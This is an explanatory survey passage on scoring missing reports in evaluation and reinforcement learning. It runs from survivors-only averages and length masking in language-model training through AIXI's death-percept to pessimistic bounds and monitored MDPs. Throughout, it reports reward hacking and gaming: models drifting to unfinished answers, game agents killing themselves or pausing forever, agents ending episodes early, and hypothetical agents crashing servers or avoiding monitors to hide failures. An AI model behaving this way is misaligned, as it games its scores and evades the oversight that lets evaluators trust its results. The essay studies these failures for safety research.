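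- The average over complete records is 0.30 / 0.55 = 0.55.
- Normalising at each step gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

Few of the B runs survive to the end, so an average over complete records at least gives them little weight. Normalising at each step instead keeps B's weight at the full 50% and treats its survival as certain.

The remedy is to add an explicit *end-of-data symbol* to the list of possible next observations. Martin and colleagues do this with an extra observation called the death-percept. Its probability is the shortfall, and once it appears it repeats forever. The probabilities now sum to 1 because the list includes an entry for receiving nothing. The forecast for Gamble becomes a 60% chance of a good report and a 40% chance of no report. The designer still has to assign the symbol a value, which Martin and colleagues set at zero.

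If the predictor is trained on real logs, someone also has to write the symbol into them. A computer inside the plant can't do this if the explosion destroys it, so the entry has to come from outside, for example from a list of runs that started. If the symbol also marks runs that an engineer stopped on schedule, the predictor will learn a single probability of silence that covers both harmless and disastrous endings.

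### Averages taken while something is alive

Some scores use every reading that arrives and still have the same fault. For example, an evaluator might divide a machine's total reward by the number of days it ran. One machine earns 0.7 a day for 100 days. Another earns 0.9 a day for ten days and then explodes. The second machine has the better average, but it earned only 0.09 a day over the full 100 days if each day after the explosion counts as 0.

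The proof about losing groups of cases applies to days as well. Ending a run removes its later days, which raises the average if those days would have been worse than the earlier ones. So a machine whose performance is about to decline scores better if it breaks down before the decline. The "while on treatment" strategy in the ICH guideline, which uses a patient's values up to some event, produces this kind of score if the event is death. Another such score is the average quality of life among patients still alive on a given date, which a treatment can raise by killing the frailest.

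These averages are harmless when no available action affects how long the run lasts. Otherwise, a careful reader would want to see how long the run lasted as well as the average. A person can weigh both numbers, but a search can maximise only one, so someone has to decide how much quality a day of survival is worth.

### What happened when developers dropped unfinished answers

Developers of language models have tested rules similar to the survivors-only rule, though without catastrophes in mind. To train a model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, they have it write several answers to each problem, and a program checks the final results. Training then makes answers that score above the average for their problem more likely and the others less likely. Every answer has a length limit, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). An answer that hits the limit contains no final result,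 so the program has nothing to check. Developers usually count such an answer as wrong. The alternative is to drop it from training, which is called *masking* or "overlong filtering".

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, ran the most informative comparison. They first show that when unfinished answers count as wrong, a model's accuracy in training is a product:

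accuracy = share of answers finished × accuracy of the finished answers

A model can therefore improve its score by finishing more often or by answering better. In one of He and colleagues' main runs, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, about 40% of answers were unfinished at the start. Over the first 100 steps, the model improved mainly by finishing more often, while the accuracy of its finished answers fell sharply. To push training towards better answers, they tried two kinds of mask on a 7-billion-parameter model, using groups of 16 answers.

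A hypothetical group of 4 correct, 4 wrong and 8 unfinished answers shows how the schemes differ. Each number indicates how strongly training raises or lowers the likelihood of that kind of answer. It is the answer's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

| Treatment of unfinished answers | Correct | Wrong | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | +1.7 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
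| Drop them from both the average and the update | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Keep them in the average, drop them from the update | +1.7 | −0.6 | 0 |

The survivors-only rule drops unfinished answers from both the average and the training update. The pushes on the finished answers then cancel out, so the rule doesn't encourage finishing overall, and an unfinished answer fares better than a wrong one. Keeping the unfinished answers in the average lowers it, which gives the finished answers a net upward push.

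Under the survivors-only scheme, the accuracy of finished answers kept rising, as He and colleagues had hoped. But the share of unfinished answers also rose steadily, and overall accuracy fell. They call this "a form of reward hacking". Overall accuracy rose when unfinished answers counted as wrong. The scheme that kept unfinished answers in the average produced a result between those two.

They then tested all three models on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, with a limit of 32,000 tokens per answer, which was enough for most answers to finish. The three were equally accurate, so the higher accuracy on finished answers hadn't come from any lasting improvement at mathematics. He and colleagues suggest that dropping so many answers may have left too little to learn from, and they used no mask in their final training.

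Other teams found that masking helped. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on an open training system for a 32-billion-parameter model, argues that penalizing unfinished answers can punish sound reasoning merely for being long. Adding a mask so that training ignored unfinished answers raised the model's score on the same competition from 30% to 36%. Later, a penalty that grew with length, from zero at 16,384 tokens to its maximum at 20,480, raised the score from 38% to 41%. The team added its techniques one after another, so the size of each gain may depend on the order.

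Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, compared training with and without a mask at four successive token limits, starting both runs at each stage from the same model. Masking clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of answers were unfinished at first, but it helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000 the unmasked model did better, scoring 71.4% against 70.2% on the 2024 competition and 48.0% against 45.1% on a set of programming problems. The first gap could be chance, since each competition score has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, but the unmasked model was ahead on all four benchmarks. It stayed ahead when both models could use 64,000 tokens.

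Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, a review of training techniques, found much the same pattern, with large benefits at 8,000 tokens and small ones at 20,000. At the higher limit, the masked models wrote longer answers than the unmasked ones, and many of the unfinished answers were endless repetition. But with masking, the proportion of overlong answers that repeated themselves without stopping fell and stayed low, whereas it grew without masking. The survivors-only formula wouldn't predict this benefit. The researchers' explanation is that penalising an interrupted answer confuses the model about where answers should end.

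A short calculation explains much of the disagreement. Let *m* be the accuracy of the finished answers and *u* the accuracy the unfinished ones would have had with more room. If a share *s* is unfinished, dropping them overstates the model's true accuracy by *s*(*m* − *u*), and counting them as wrong understates it by *su*, so dropping them gives the smaller error when *u* is more than half of *m*. A tight limit interrupts much good reasoning, so *u* is probably high. At a generous limit, most of what remains unfinished is rambling, and *u* is close to zero. In Gamble, *u* is zero, so dropping the missing cases is the wrong choice. Dropping them causes no error in Outage, where *u* equals *m*. The calculation covers only the accuracy of the score and doesn't show how further training will change the model.

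*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise between masking all unfinished answers and masking none when training models to write code. The more unfinished answers were masked, the faster answers lengthened and the closer their length settled to the limit. When all of them were masked, performance climbed quickly and then dropped. The paper's method masks a random share of the unfinished answers, but never one whose last 128 tokens repeat the 128 before. This keeps the penalty on answers that end in repetition and removes it from some of the more promising ones. Training was steadier than with either full masking or none, and performance ended higher.

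The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *ScienceIDE* (2026), which turns scientific software into training tasks for agents, compares one run with a mask and one without. Without the mask, reward rose and then collapsed, and the share of attempts that ran out of budget went from 29% to 39%. With the mask, that share fell from 28.9% to 2.3%. The unmasked agent learned to write much shorter turns, down from 1,125 tokens to 327, but it finished fewer tasks. One pair of runs can't establish a general rule, but it shows that a masked model doesn't always drift towards the limit. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a project where most answers were long for good reasons, so the mask threw away most of each batch and learning stalled. Verma responded by raising the limit, and recommends always checking what fraction of the data such a setting discards.

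Agent developers have also started to distinguish between kinds of missing results. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) keeps unfinished attempts in the group average and drops them only from the update, like the intermediate scheme that He and colleagues tested. *Maco-RL* (2026) sorts them by cause. If a server fails, it drops the attempt from both the average and the update, so the fault neither counts against the agent nor makes its other attempts look better by comparison. In one of its four task environments, where overruns may come from repeated or invalid actions, an agent that exhausts its budget scores zero and the attempt stays in training. This is the distinction between Outage and Gamble, and it works as long as the agent can't cause the server failures. An agent that could crash the server whenever a task was going badly could erase its failures without penalty.

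### How an unfinished answer differs from a catastrophe

The experiments show that a score computed only from the cases that report back can rise while results get worse, and that a learner can drift toward this outcome without planning to. They don't show how often this would happen with disasters, because an unfinished answer is a much milder kind of missing report. The evaluator has all the text up to the limit and knows why it stopped. The best argument for masking an unfinished answer is that it may well have been heading toward a good one, whereas a disaster that destroys the sensors is known to be terrible even if nobody records it. Unfinished answers are also common, often a third of the data, so the effects of a bad rule appear within a few hundred steps.

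The most important difference is that developers can check their mistake by rerunning a model with a longer limit, while nobody can rerun an explosion. He and colleagues noticed the problem because they kept counting unfinished answers when they measured overall accuracy. If they had tracked only the finished ones, they would have seen steady improvement. They could then give the same models a limit four times as long and find out how good the answers really were.

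## Giving every missing report the same fixed value

An evaluator can avoid the problem with survivors-only averages by choosing one score in advance and giving it to every missing report, regardless of the action or the last sensor readings. In the general scoring formula, *r* becomes a constant, *c*. Developers who count a language model's unfinished answers as wrong use this rule with *c* = 0.

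### When losing reports raises the score

Suppose that a share *m* of an action's cases would have reported an average of *u*, and that a change of plan silences them. Those cases used to add *mu* to the score and now add *mc*. Nothing else in the sum changes, so the score changes by

*mc* − *mu* = *m*(*c* − *u*)

Ending the measurement therefore raises the score exactly when *c* is greater than *u*. If *c* is 0.5, preventing reports of 0.2 in a tenth of all cases raises the score by 0.03.

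This improves on averaging the survivors because the break-even point stays where the designer set it, instead of rising each time a bad report disappears. The remaining reports also don't gain weight, so losing a given group of cases changes the score by the same amount however many other cases report. A plan that wrecks its sensors in all but one in a million attempts scores about *c*, while averaging the survivors could give it a score of 1.

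If *c* is 0, the lowest score a report can show, losing a report can never raise the score, which is the main advantage of a low constant. An agent that has already caused a disaster neither gains nor loses by destroying the record of it. A constant below 0 would give the agent a reason to keep the sensors working, but that incentive has side effects.

### No constant suits all four plans

Careful still scores 0.7 and Fake 1, whatever the value of *c*. Gamble scores 0.54 + 0.4*c* and Outage scores 0.4 + 0.5*c*.

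| Value of *c* | Careful | Gamble | Outage | Order of the honest plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.40 | Careful, Gamble, Outage |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.65 | Gamble, Careful, Outage |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.80 | Gamble, Outage, Careful |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.90 | Gamble, Outage, Careful |
| True averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.80 | Outage, Careful, Gamble |

Careful beats Gamble only if *c* is below 0.4, and Outage beats Careful only if *c* is above 0.6. No number satisfies both conditions. Any value between 0.4 and 0.6 fails both and reverses the correct order of the honest plans. That range includes 0.5, which a designer might pick to be neutral. Outage beats Gamble only if *c* is above 1.4, which is outside the scale.

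When reports are honest, the error in a plan's score is the share of missing cases times the difference between *c* and the true value of those cases. The missing cases are worth 0 under Gamble and 0.8 under Outage, so no single *c* scores both plans correctly.

A constant works if missing reports all have much the same cause, because the designer can then set *c* to the average value of the cases that go missing. A constant also preserves the ranking of actions if harmless faults affect them all equally often. For example, a fault that loses a tenth of each action's reports at random multiplies every score by 0.9 and adds 0.1*c*, which doesn't change the order of the scores.

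Small differences in reliability may not matter much. With *c* at 0, a version of Outage that loses a share *q* of its reports scores 0.8 × (1 − *q*), which is above Careful's 0.7 as long as *q* is below 12.5%. So an evaluator who wants to use a constant of 0 can make it much safer by buying better cables so that fewer reports are lost.

### An agent for which death is worth zero

Many scoring systems give missing reports a fixed value that nobody chose. If the score is a running total of rewards and the record stops, the later steps add nothing, which is the same as scoring each of them 0. Whether a 0 is a punishment depends on the other rewards.

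Martin and colleagues worked this out exactly for AIXI, the idealised agent whose semimeasure loss they read as its chance of dying. The agent ranks policies by a weighted average of future rewards, which one can write as

*V* = (1/Γ) × Σ*k* *γ*ₖ × P(alive at step *k*) × E[*r*ₖ | alive at step *k*]

Here *r*ₖ is the reward at step *k*, *γ*ₖ is the weight on that step, and Γ is the sum of the weights. The average has no terms for steps after death, but the formula still divides by Γ, which includes their weights.

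Their Theorem 5 compares an environment where observations can stop with one where the agent instead receives the death-percept forever, with a reward of 0. In reinforcement learning, a state that the agent can never leave is called an *absorbing state*. The theorem proves that every policy has the same value in both environments, because the second environment only adds a term to the sum for each history that ends in the absorbing state, and each of those terms is multiplied by a reward of 0. The agent therefore behaves as if death were worth 0, although no part of its design refers to death.

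The next two results concern a version of the agent that knows its true environment. Martin and colleagues assume that at least one available action always has a value other than 0.

- **Theorem 7:** if no reward is ever negative, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death. That action is worth 0, and some other action is worth more.
- **Theorem 8:** if every reward is negative and a fatal action is available, the agent takes a fatal action. Death is still worth 0, but now everything else is worth less.

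Theorem 7 covers only certain death, so it doesn't make the agent cautious about risks. An agent that scores a missing report as 0 would still choose Gamble, which it values at 0.54, over a safe plan it values at 0.5. That choice is right if a disaster really is worth 0 on the same scale, but terrible if the designer should have scored it at −100.

Both theorems are about an agent losing its own observations, but the same algebra applies to an evaluator who adds up the rewards in the reports that arrive.

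### Why adding a constant to every reward reverses behaviour

Adding the same number to every reward is normally harmless. If observations never stop, adding *k* raises the value of every policy by *k*, and the best policy stays the best. If they can stop, a policy collects *k* only while it survives:

new value = old value + *k* × (expected share of the weighted time spent alive)

A positive *k* therefore favours policies that last longer, and a negative *k* favours those that end sooner. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is still harmless, because 0 stays 0.

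The four plans show the reversal. If we subtract 1 from every report, so that the scale runs from −1 to 0, but leave silence at 0, Careful scores −0.3, Outage −0.1, Gamble −0.06 and Fake 0. This is the same order as in the table with *c* at 1, because the order depends only on the gap between silence and the other scores. A plan that destroyed the sensors every time would score 0, level with Fake and above every honest plan. A designer could cause this by subtracting something from the rewards just for convenience.

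The remedy is to give missing reports an explicit value, as the death-percept allows, and to shift that value together with all the others. Martin and colleagues also suggest using the effect as a safeguard, since an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself as soon as it was competent enough to do so, before it could improve itself into something more dangerous. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a safety risk. The formal definition of death covers anything that stops the observations, so the agent would value an explosion that destroyed the building as highly as a clean shutdown.

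### Training episodes that end early

Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same problem. It usually divides training into episodes, and the standard code adds no reward after an episode ends. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on training fast driving, sets out the calculation. The learner estimates the value of an action as its immediate reward plus a discounted estimate of everything that follows. If a collision ends the episode, the second part disappears, so the estimate covers only what happens up to the first crash. If driving earns points, a driver that crashes loses all the points it could have earned later. But if the driver loses a point for each second on the track, as it might in a race against the clock, it can limit its losses by crashing at the first corner.

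Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied this bias in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, a paper on imitation learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert. In the method they examined, a discriminator network estimates the probability *D* that a given step came from the expert, and the agent receives more reward for steps that look more like the expert's. They noted that one popular reward formula, −log(1 − *D*), is always positive, while another, log *D*, is always negative. With either formula, the reward was 0 for the time after an episode ended, so the positive formula encourages the agent to prolong the episode and the negative one encourages it to end the episode early.

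Their example of delay has three positions. The expert moves from the first to the second and then to the goal. An agent could also step back from the second position to the first and repeat the loop. The step back earns about 0 because the expert never makes it, but each step from the first position to the second earns 0.3, and the step to the goal earns 0.477. If the agent discounts the future by 1% per step, the expert's route is worth 0.77, a route with one loop is worth 1.06, and looping forever would be worth about 15.

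A formula that can give both positive and negative rewards doesn't solve the problem. Early in training, the discriminator can easily distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's, so most steps earn a penalty. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents commonly learned to finish the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

Two of their experiments show how strong the effect can be. In one, they fixed the discriminator at 0.5 for a simulated one-legged hopping robot, so every step received the same positive reward and the expert's recordings played no part. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score, because being rewarded for keeping the episode going taught it a good part of the task. In the other, a simulated robot arm had to reach a block as fast as possible, or push one block against another. With the always-positive formula and 600 human demonstrations,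 the arm completely failed to learn what the humans were doing.

The arm learned quickly once the researchers stopped fixing the value of an ended episode at 0. They added a flag meaning "this episode is over" to the data, including the expert's recordings, and let the discriminator learn a reward for it. If the expert usually finishes, finishing earns a good reward. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes a practical drawback of this method. It turns every task with a fixed end into an endless one, and someone has to modify each environment to add the extra state.

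This method has a more serious limit for catastrophes. After an episode ends, the data contain only the flag, so a completed job and a fatal crash look identical from then on and differ only in the steps up to the last one before the end. The method learns a better constant, but still uses the same one for every kind of ending.

A constant can also be too low. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, trained a simulated lunar lander whose supervisor could press an emergency stop. Starting from an existing policy, they ran one test with no reward or penalty for a stop, so further training should have left the policy unchanged. But they also marked each stop as the end of the episode. The lander learned to avoid stops above all else, and its success rate collapsed. They attribute this to the fact that a stopped lander can't collect any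 later rewards, which makes a stop work as a heavy penalty even though nobody set one.

They solved this by treating a stop as a *truncation*. The recording still ends, but the learner replaces the constant with its own estimate of what the lander would have gone on to earn from its position when stopped. This suits an emergency stop because the lander was still in working order.

Some newer methods state the constant explicitly. *ESPO* (2026) trains language models and cuts some of their answers short. It gives a reward of 0 for each step before the cut, a chosen failure reward at the cut, and nothing afterwards. The paper argues against spreading a penalty over the steps, because the model could then reduce the penalty by changing how widely its scores for possible next words vary, without getting better at the task.

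### Games in which stopping paid

Two older examples from video games fit the formula well. In *Road Runner*, the player controls a bird chased by a coyote. Learning agents learned that dying at exactly the right moment let them repeat part of Level 1, where they earned more points than on the unfamiliar Level 2. The points from the replay correspond to *c*, and the expected points on Level 2 correspond to *u*. The agents killed themselves because *c* was greater than *u*.

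In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues counted any death on Level 1 as a catastrophe and tried to prevent it. A person watched the agent for about four and a half hours and blocked dangerous moves. The researchers then trained a neural network to imitate those decisions. An early version of this network kept deaths rare for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The network apparently failed to detect the danger in such an unusual place, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the network's training data and trained it again. The death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 for an unsupervised agent.

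They also tested a low constant on its own by penalizing another agent for dying on Level 1 but not blocking its moves after the initial human supervision. The penalty exceeded the best total score by 15,000 points, so dying could never raise the agent's total. Deaths became much rarer than without supervision, but the rate didn't appear to be falling to zero. The same thing happened in *Pong*, where Saunders and colleagues traced it to forgetting. After the agent had avoided the forbidden area for a while, further training overwrote what it had learned about the penalty, and it had to enter the area again to relearn it. A low enough constant removes the reason to cause a disaster, but a real agent also has to learn the constant and remember it.

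The other example is a program from 2013 that played old Nintendo games. It recorded which numbers in the console's memory went up while a person played, then searched for button presses that would make them go up again. It played *Tetris* badly, piling the pieces up carelessly because placing each one immediately earned a few points. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it paused and never resumed, which preserved the numbers that a loss would have reset.

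The same program also paused *Bubble Bobble* when it was down to its last life. It waited about a thousand frames until its search found a promising sequence of moves, then resumed and killed three monsters. Some counters in memory, such as the position in the music, kept rising during a pause, so the program probably counted waiting as slow progress.

### What testers do with a crashed run

People who test AI agents have to decide how to score runs that break down, and two papers from 2026 do this differently. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* gives 0 to a run that ends because its isolated test computer crashed or a connection timed out. *Benchmarks as Software*, which analyses results from the Terminal-Bench benchmark, leaves out such runs, which made up about 27% of the total. If an agent would pass 60% of its tasks and random faults end 27% of its runs, scoring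 those runs as 0 gives a pass rate of 44%, while leaving them out gives 60%.

Leaving missing reports out is more accurate than scoring them as zero if the agent can't cause the faults. Scoring them as zero prevents an agent from gaining by crashing the test computer, but it unfairly penalizes an agent that takes longer over its work and so encounters more random faults.

An evaluator who can still inspect the result doesn't need a fixed value. For runs that exceed their time limit, *Benchmarks as Software* uses neither rule and instead grades whatever the agent left on the computer. Of these runs, 11.8% pass, and a fixed score of 0 would have been wrong for every run that passed.

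The value given to a missing report can also be too high without anyone noticing. The benchmark τ-bench tests customer-service agents mainly by checking whether a database ends up in the right state. When the agent should refuse a request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the database shouldn't change. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. So an agent that solves 30% of the airline tasks would score higher by doing nothing on all of them.

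Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, report that a software fault in their own testing system silently recorded every failed script as a success.

### Circuits in which a cut wire means danger

Alarm engineers have long preferred to give missing reports the lowest value. In a closed-loop burglar alarm, a small current runs continuously through a switch on each door and window. Opening a door breaks the circuit and sets off the alarm, and so does cutting the wire. If the alarm went off only when opening a door started a current, a burglar could disable it by cutting the wire.

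Railways use the same idea to detect trains. The American engineer William Robinson patented the closed track circuit in 1872. A battery at one end of a section of track sends a current along the rails to a relay, an electrically operated switch, at the other end. While the current reaches the relay, the signal can show clear. When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the current, so the relay switches the signal to danger. A broken rail, a flat battery or a cut wire usually has the same effect.

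The drawback is that harmless faults stop trains, just as a constant of 0 gives Outage too low a score. Railways can accept this because a delay is much less harmful than a collision, and because someone inspects the line when a signal is stuck at danger. A search through possible plans has no such follow-up. If it scores Outage at 0.4, it moves on to another plan and nobody finds out that the fault was harmless.

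The design also doesn't protect against false reassurance, which is Fake's method. Rust or crushed leaves on the rails can insulate a train's wheels, so the current keeps flowing and the signal shows clear with a train in the section. A burglar can likewise keep the current flowing in a simple alarm by bridging the loop with a piece of wire before opening the door.

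## Assuming the worst about what was not observed

If reports are scored from 0 to 1, giving every missing report a 0 assumes the worst about it. An evaluator who chooses 0 for this reason claims to know only how low the missing score could be, not what it would have been. The evaluator then picks the plan with the best guaranteed score.

### How much the missing reports could change

If the reports that arrive are accurate, counting every missing report as 0 gives the lowest value the true average could have, and counting every one as 1 gives the highest. Statisticians call this *partial identification* because the data narrow the true average to a range, not a single value. The width of the range equals the share of reports that are missing.

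| Plan | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gamble | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Outage | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Fake | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Among the three honest plans, Careful has the highest lower bound. The lower bounds equal the scores produced by a constant of 0, but the full range also shows whether the choice depends on an assumption. If a plan reports in 95% of cases and averages 0.9 in those cases, its true average must be between 0.855 and 0.905, so it beats Careful whatever happened in the cases without reports. The ranges for Gamble and Outage both include 0.7, so an evaluator who rejects them is relying on a pessimistic assumption rather than on data.

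Outside knowledge can narrow a range. If an inspection shows that Outage's silent runs are worth more than 0.6 on average, Outage's lower bound rises above Careful's score. For Gamble's lower bound to do the same, its silent runs would have to be worth more than 0.4 on average. The evaluator needs only a guaranteed minimum for the silent runs, which is often easier to establish than their exact average.

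Another way to choose between ranges is to pick the highest upper bound, which selects Gamble. *Minimax regret* instead picks the plan with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best alternative. Between Careful and Gamble, it picks Gamble, because Careful could fall short by 0.94 − 0.7 = 0.24 and Gamble by only 0.7 − 0.54 = 0.16. Adding Outage switches the choice to Careful, because Gamble could now fall short of Outage by 0.9 − 0.54 = 0.36. In a search that keeps generating new plans, the choice between two old ones could flip repeatedly. Comparing lower bounds avoids this, because a plan's lower bound doesn't depend on the alternatives.

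### Reading the missing probability as ignorance

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) applies the same idea to the shortfall in AIXI's probabilities. Martin and colleagues read this shortfall as a chance of death, but Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to read it as total ignorance about what comes next. A program in AIXI's mixture that stops producing output may simply be a poor predictor, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to match a real chance of death.

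Under this reading, the agent's beliefs form a *credal set*, which is a whole collection of probability distributions. A distribution *p* belongs to the set if it gives every event *A* at least the probability that the semimeasure *ν* gives it:

*p*(*A*) ≥ *ν*(*A*)

For Gamble, the credal set contains every way of spreading the unassigned 0.4 over the possible reports, including giving all of it to good ones. The expected score can be anything from 0.54 to 0.94, as in the table.

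The agent still needs one number for each plan. Wyeth and Hutter use the *Choquet integral*, which for a score *f* that is never negative is

∫ *ν*(*f* ≥ *b*) d*b*, with *b* running from 0 upwards

The integral adds up, over all levels *b*, the guaranteed probability, under the semimeasure, of a score of at least *b*. Under Gamble, this probability is 0.6 for every level above 0 and up to 0.9, and 0 for higher levels, so the integral is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If no report could ever show less than 0.2, a score of at least 0.2 would be certain, and the integral would be 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.62. Wyeth and Hutter cite an older theorem showing that the integral always equals the lowest expected score in the credal set, so maximising it means choosing by the lower bound.

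Their Theorem 11 shows that the Choquet integral equals AIXI's usual value when there are finitely many possible rewards, none is negative, and one is 0. The worst continuation of a record that breaks off is then a reward of 0 forever, which adds nothing to the total. Death also adds nothing, so an agent that assumes the worst ranks all policies the same way as an agent that expects to die.

The two readings differ on other reward scales. As the previous section showed, subtracting a constant from every reward can make death attractive to an agent that values it at 0. With the Choquet integral, the subtraction also lowers the value of the worst possible continuation, so every policy loses the same amount and their ranking doesn't change.

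### A risky action that pessimism prefers

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the usual value with a "perilous" environment that has two actions. The safe action always earns a reward of 1. The risky action earns 2, but each use has a 50% chance of ending the record before the reward arrives. Successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1.

Always taking the safe action is worth 1. If the agent always takes the risky action, the record is still running at step *t* with probability 2^−*t*, which happens to equal the weight on that step. Let *r* be the reward that the agent assumes for each step after the record stops. The risky policy is then worth

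Σ*t* 2^−*t* × [2 × 2^−*t* + *r* × (1 − 2^−*t*)] = 2/3 + 2*r*/3

All the readings of the shortfall fit this formula:

- **Death:** with *r* = 0, the risky policy is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe.
- **Normalisation:** the agent assumes that the record continues as before, so *r* = 2 and the risky policy is worth 2.
- **Ignorance with the worst assumed:** the only rewards in this environment are 1 and 2, so the worst possible continuation has *r* = 1. The risky policy is worth 4/3, and the agent takes the risk.

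Wyeth and Hutter point out that the Choquet integral is higher than the usual value here because the scale of possible rewards doesn't include 0. The difference is large enough to reverse the choice. The agent prefers the safe action only if *r* is below 1/2. If the designer added 0 to the scale, the agent would switch to the safe action, even if no action ever gave that reward.

So assuming the worst protects against a catastrophe only if the scale includes a value bad enough to represent one. Scales built from past reports often don't, because a disaster that destroys the sensors produces no report. If the worst report on record is 0.5 and the evaluator takes that as the minimum, Gamble's lower bound is 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, which beats Careful. Customer ratings have a similar limit, since one star is the lowest score a restaurant can get, whether a customer waits too long for a table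 or dies of food poisoning.

### Rewards that exist although nobody sees them

Both of these methods assign a value to a whole plan or history. An agent that learns by trial and error can instead identify which particular rewards it has never seen. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) defines a formal setting for such an agent. Its example is a household robot that learns from its owner's reactions. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, nobody reacts, but the spill is still bad.

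In this framework, the environment produces a reward for every action, and a separate *monitor*, such as a person or a set of sensors, determines what the agent sees. The agent sees either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means "unobserved reward". It can influence the monitor, for example by pressing a button or staying in view of a camera. But its goal is always to maximise the true rewards, seen or unseen, plus any rewards or penalties for monitoring, so damaging a sensor doesn't change the true reward for a spill.

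Parisi and colleagues use a small grid to show why unobserved rewards, marked ⊥, need careful treatment. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −10 for entering a penalty square, and −0.2 for each monitored step. An agent that counted ⊥ as 0 walked across the penalty squares unmonitored, then chose to be monitored as it reached the goal. An agent that skipped unobserved rewards in its updates always chose to be monitored. When a button controlled the monitor, this second agent moved at random whenever the monitor was off, because it had learned nothing about that situation.

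Clipping rewards, a common practice, can also hide a bad outcome. Suppose one loop gives rewards of −10 and 2, and another gives 1 and −1. If the monitor clips all rewards to between −1 and 1, the two loops look equally good.

The problem is solvable if the agent can keep returning to every situation, every reward is visible at least sometimes, and the monitor never shows a false number. The agent can then estimate each reward from the times it is visible and use that estimate when the reward is hidden. If some rewards are never visible, the agent can't learn from experience which policy is best.

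### Learning to avoid what never shows a reward

In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) designed an algorithm for that unsolvable case. They call two problems indistinguishable if they differ only in rewards that the agent can never see. The *minimax-optimal* policy is the best policy for the problem that is indistinguishable from the real one and gives every hidden reward its lowest possible value. Suppose going right leads to a snake, going up leads to gold bars, and going left leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, but the agent can never see which. The minimax-optimal policy is to go up, even if the treasure is on the left.

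A learner can't simply avoid everything it hasn't seen, because at the start it has seen nothing. The algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode:

1. In an "optimise" episode, the agent plans with its current estimates. It adds a bonus for uncertainty that shrinks with experience, but gives the lowest possible reward to any action whose reward it has never seen.
2. In an "observe" episode, the agent seeks out rewards it hasn't seen. After *n* failed attempts to see one, it uses 1 − exp(−*β*/*n*) as an upper limit on the chance that the next attempt will succeed, where *β* sets the level of confidence. With *β* = 3, the limit is 95% after one failure, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred.

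As the limit falls, the agent has less reason to keep trying, and the pessimistic estimate takes over.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy is within *ε* of the minimax-optimal value at all but a limited number of steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors, that number grows in proportion to

|*S*| × |*A*| × *H* / (*ε*³ × (1 − *γ*)⁵ × *ρ*)

Here |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of situations and actions, *H* is the maximum length of an episode, *γ* is the discount factor, and *ρ* is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. They also show that the dependence on 1/*ρ* is essentially unavoidable. This guarantee is of little use for catastrophes, because the agent learns which rewards are hidden by trying the actions repeatedly in episodes that restart, and nobody can restart a plant after an explosion.

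The main experiment used a grid containing a treasure worth 1, gold bars worth 0.1, a snake worth −10, and several squares whose reward of −10 the agent never observed. The earlier algorithm, Directed-E², started with random guesses about rewards. It never received evidence about the squares with hidden rewards, so it never corrected its guesses and kept entering those squares. The new algorithm learned to go around them to the treasure. It still learned this, though more slowly, when the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time it was switched on. It also did better than Directed-E² on 43 of 48 other tasks and about equally well on the remaining five.

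The algorithm needed both kinds of episode. Removing pessimism made the agent visit the hidden squares endlessly, and removing the "observe" episodes made it give up too early on rewards that were merely hard to see. However, the hidden squares really were as bad as the agent assumed, so the experiment couldn't show what the agent loses by avoiding something good. Kazemipour and colleagues note that Directed-E² eventually finds the minimax-optimal policy if its initial guesses are pessimistic.

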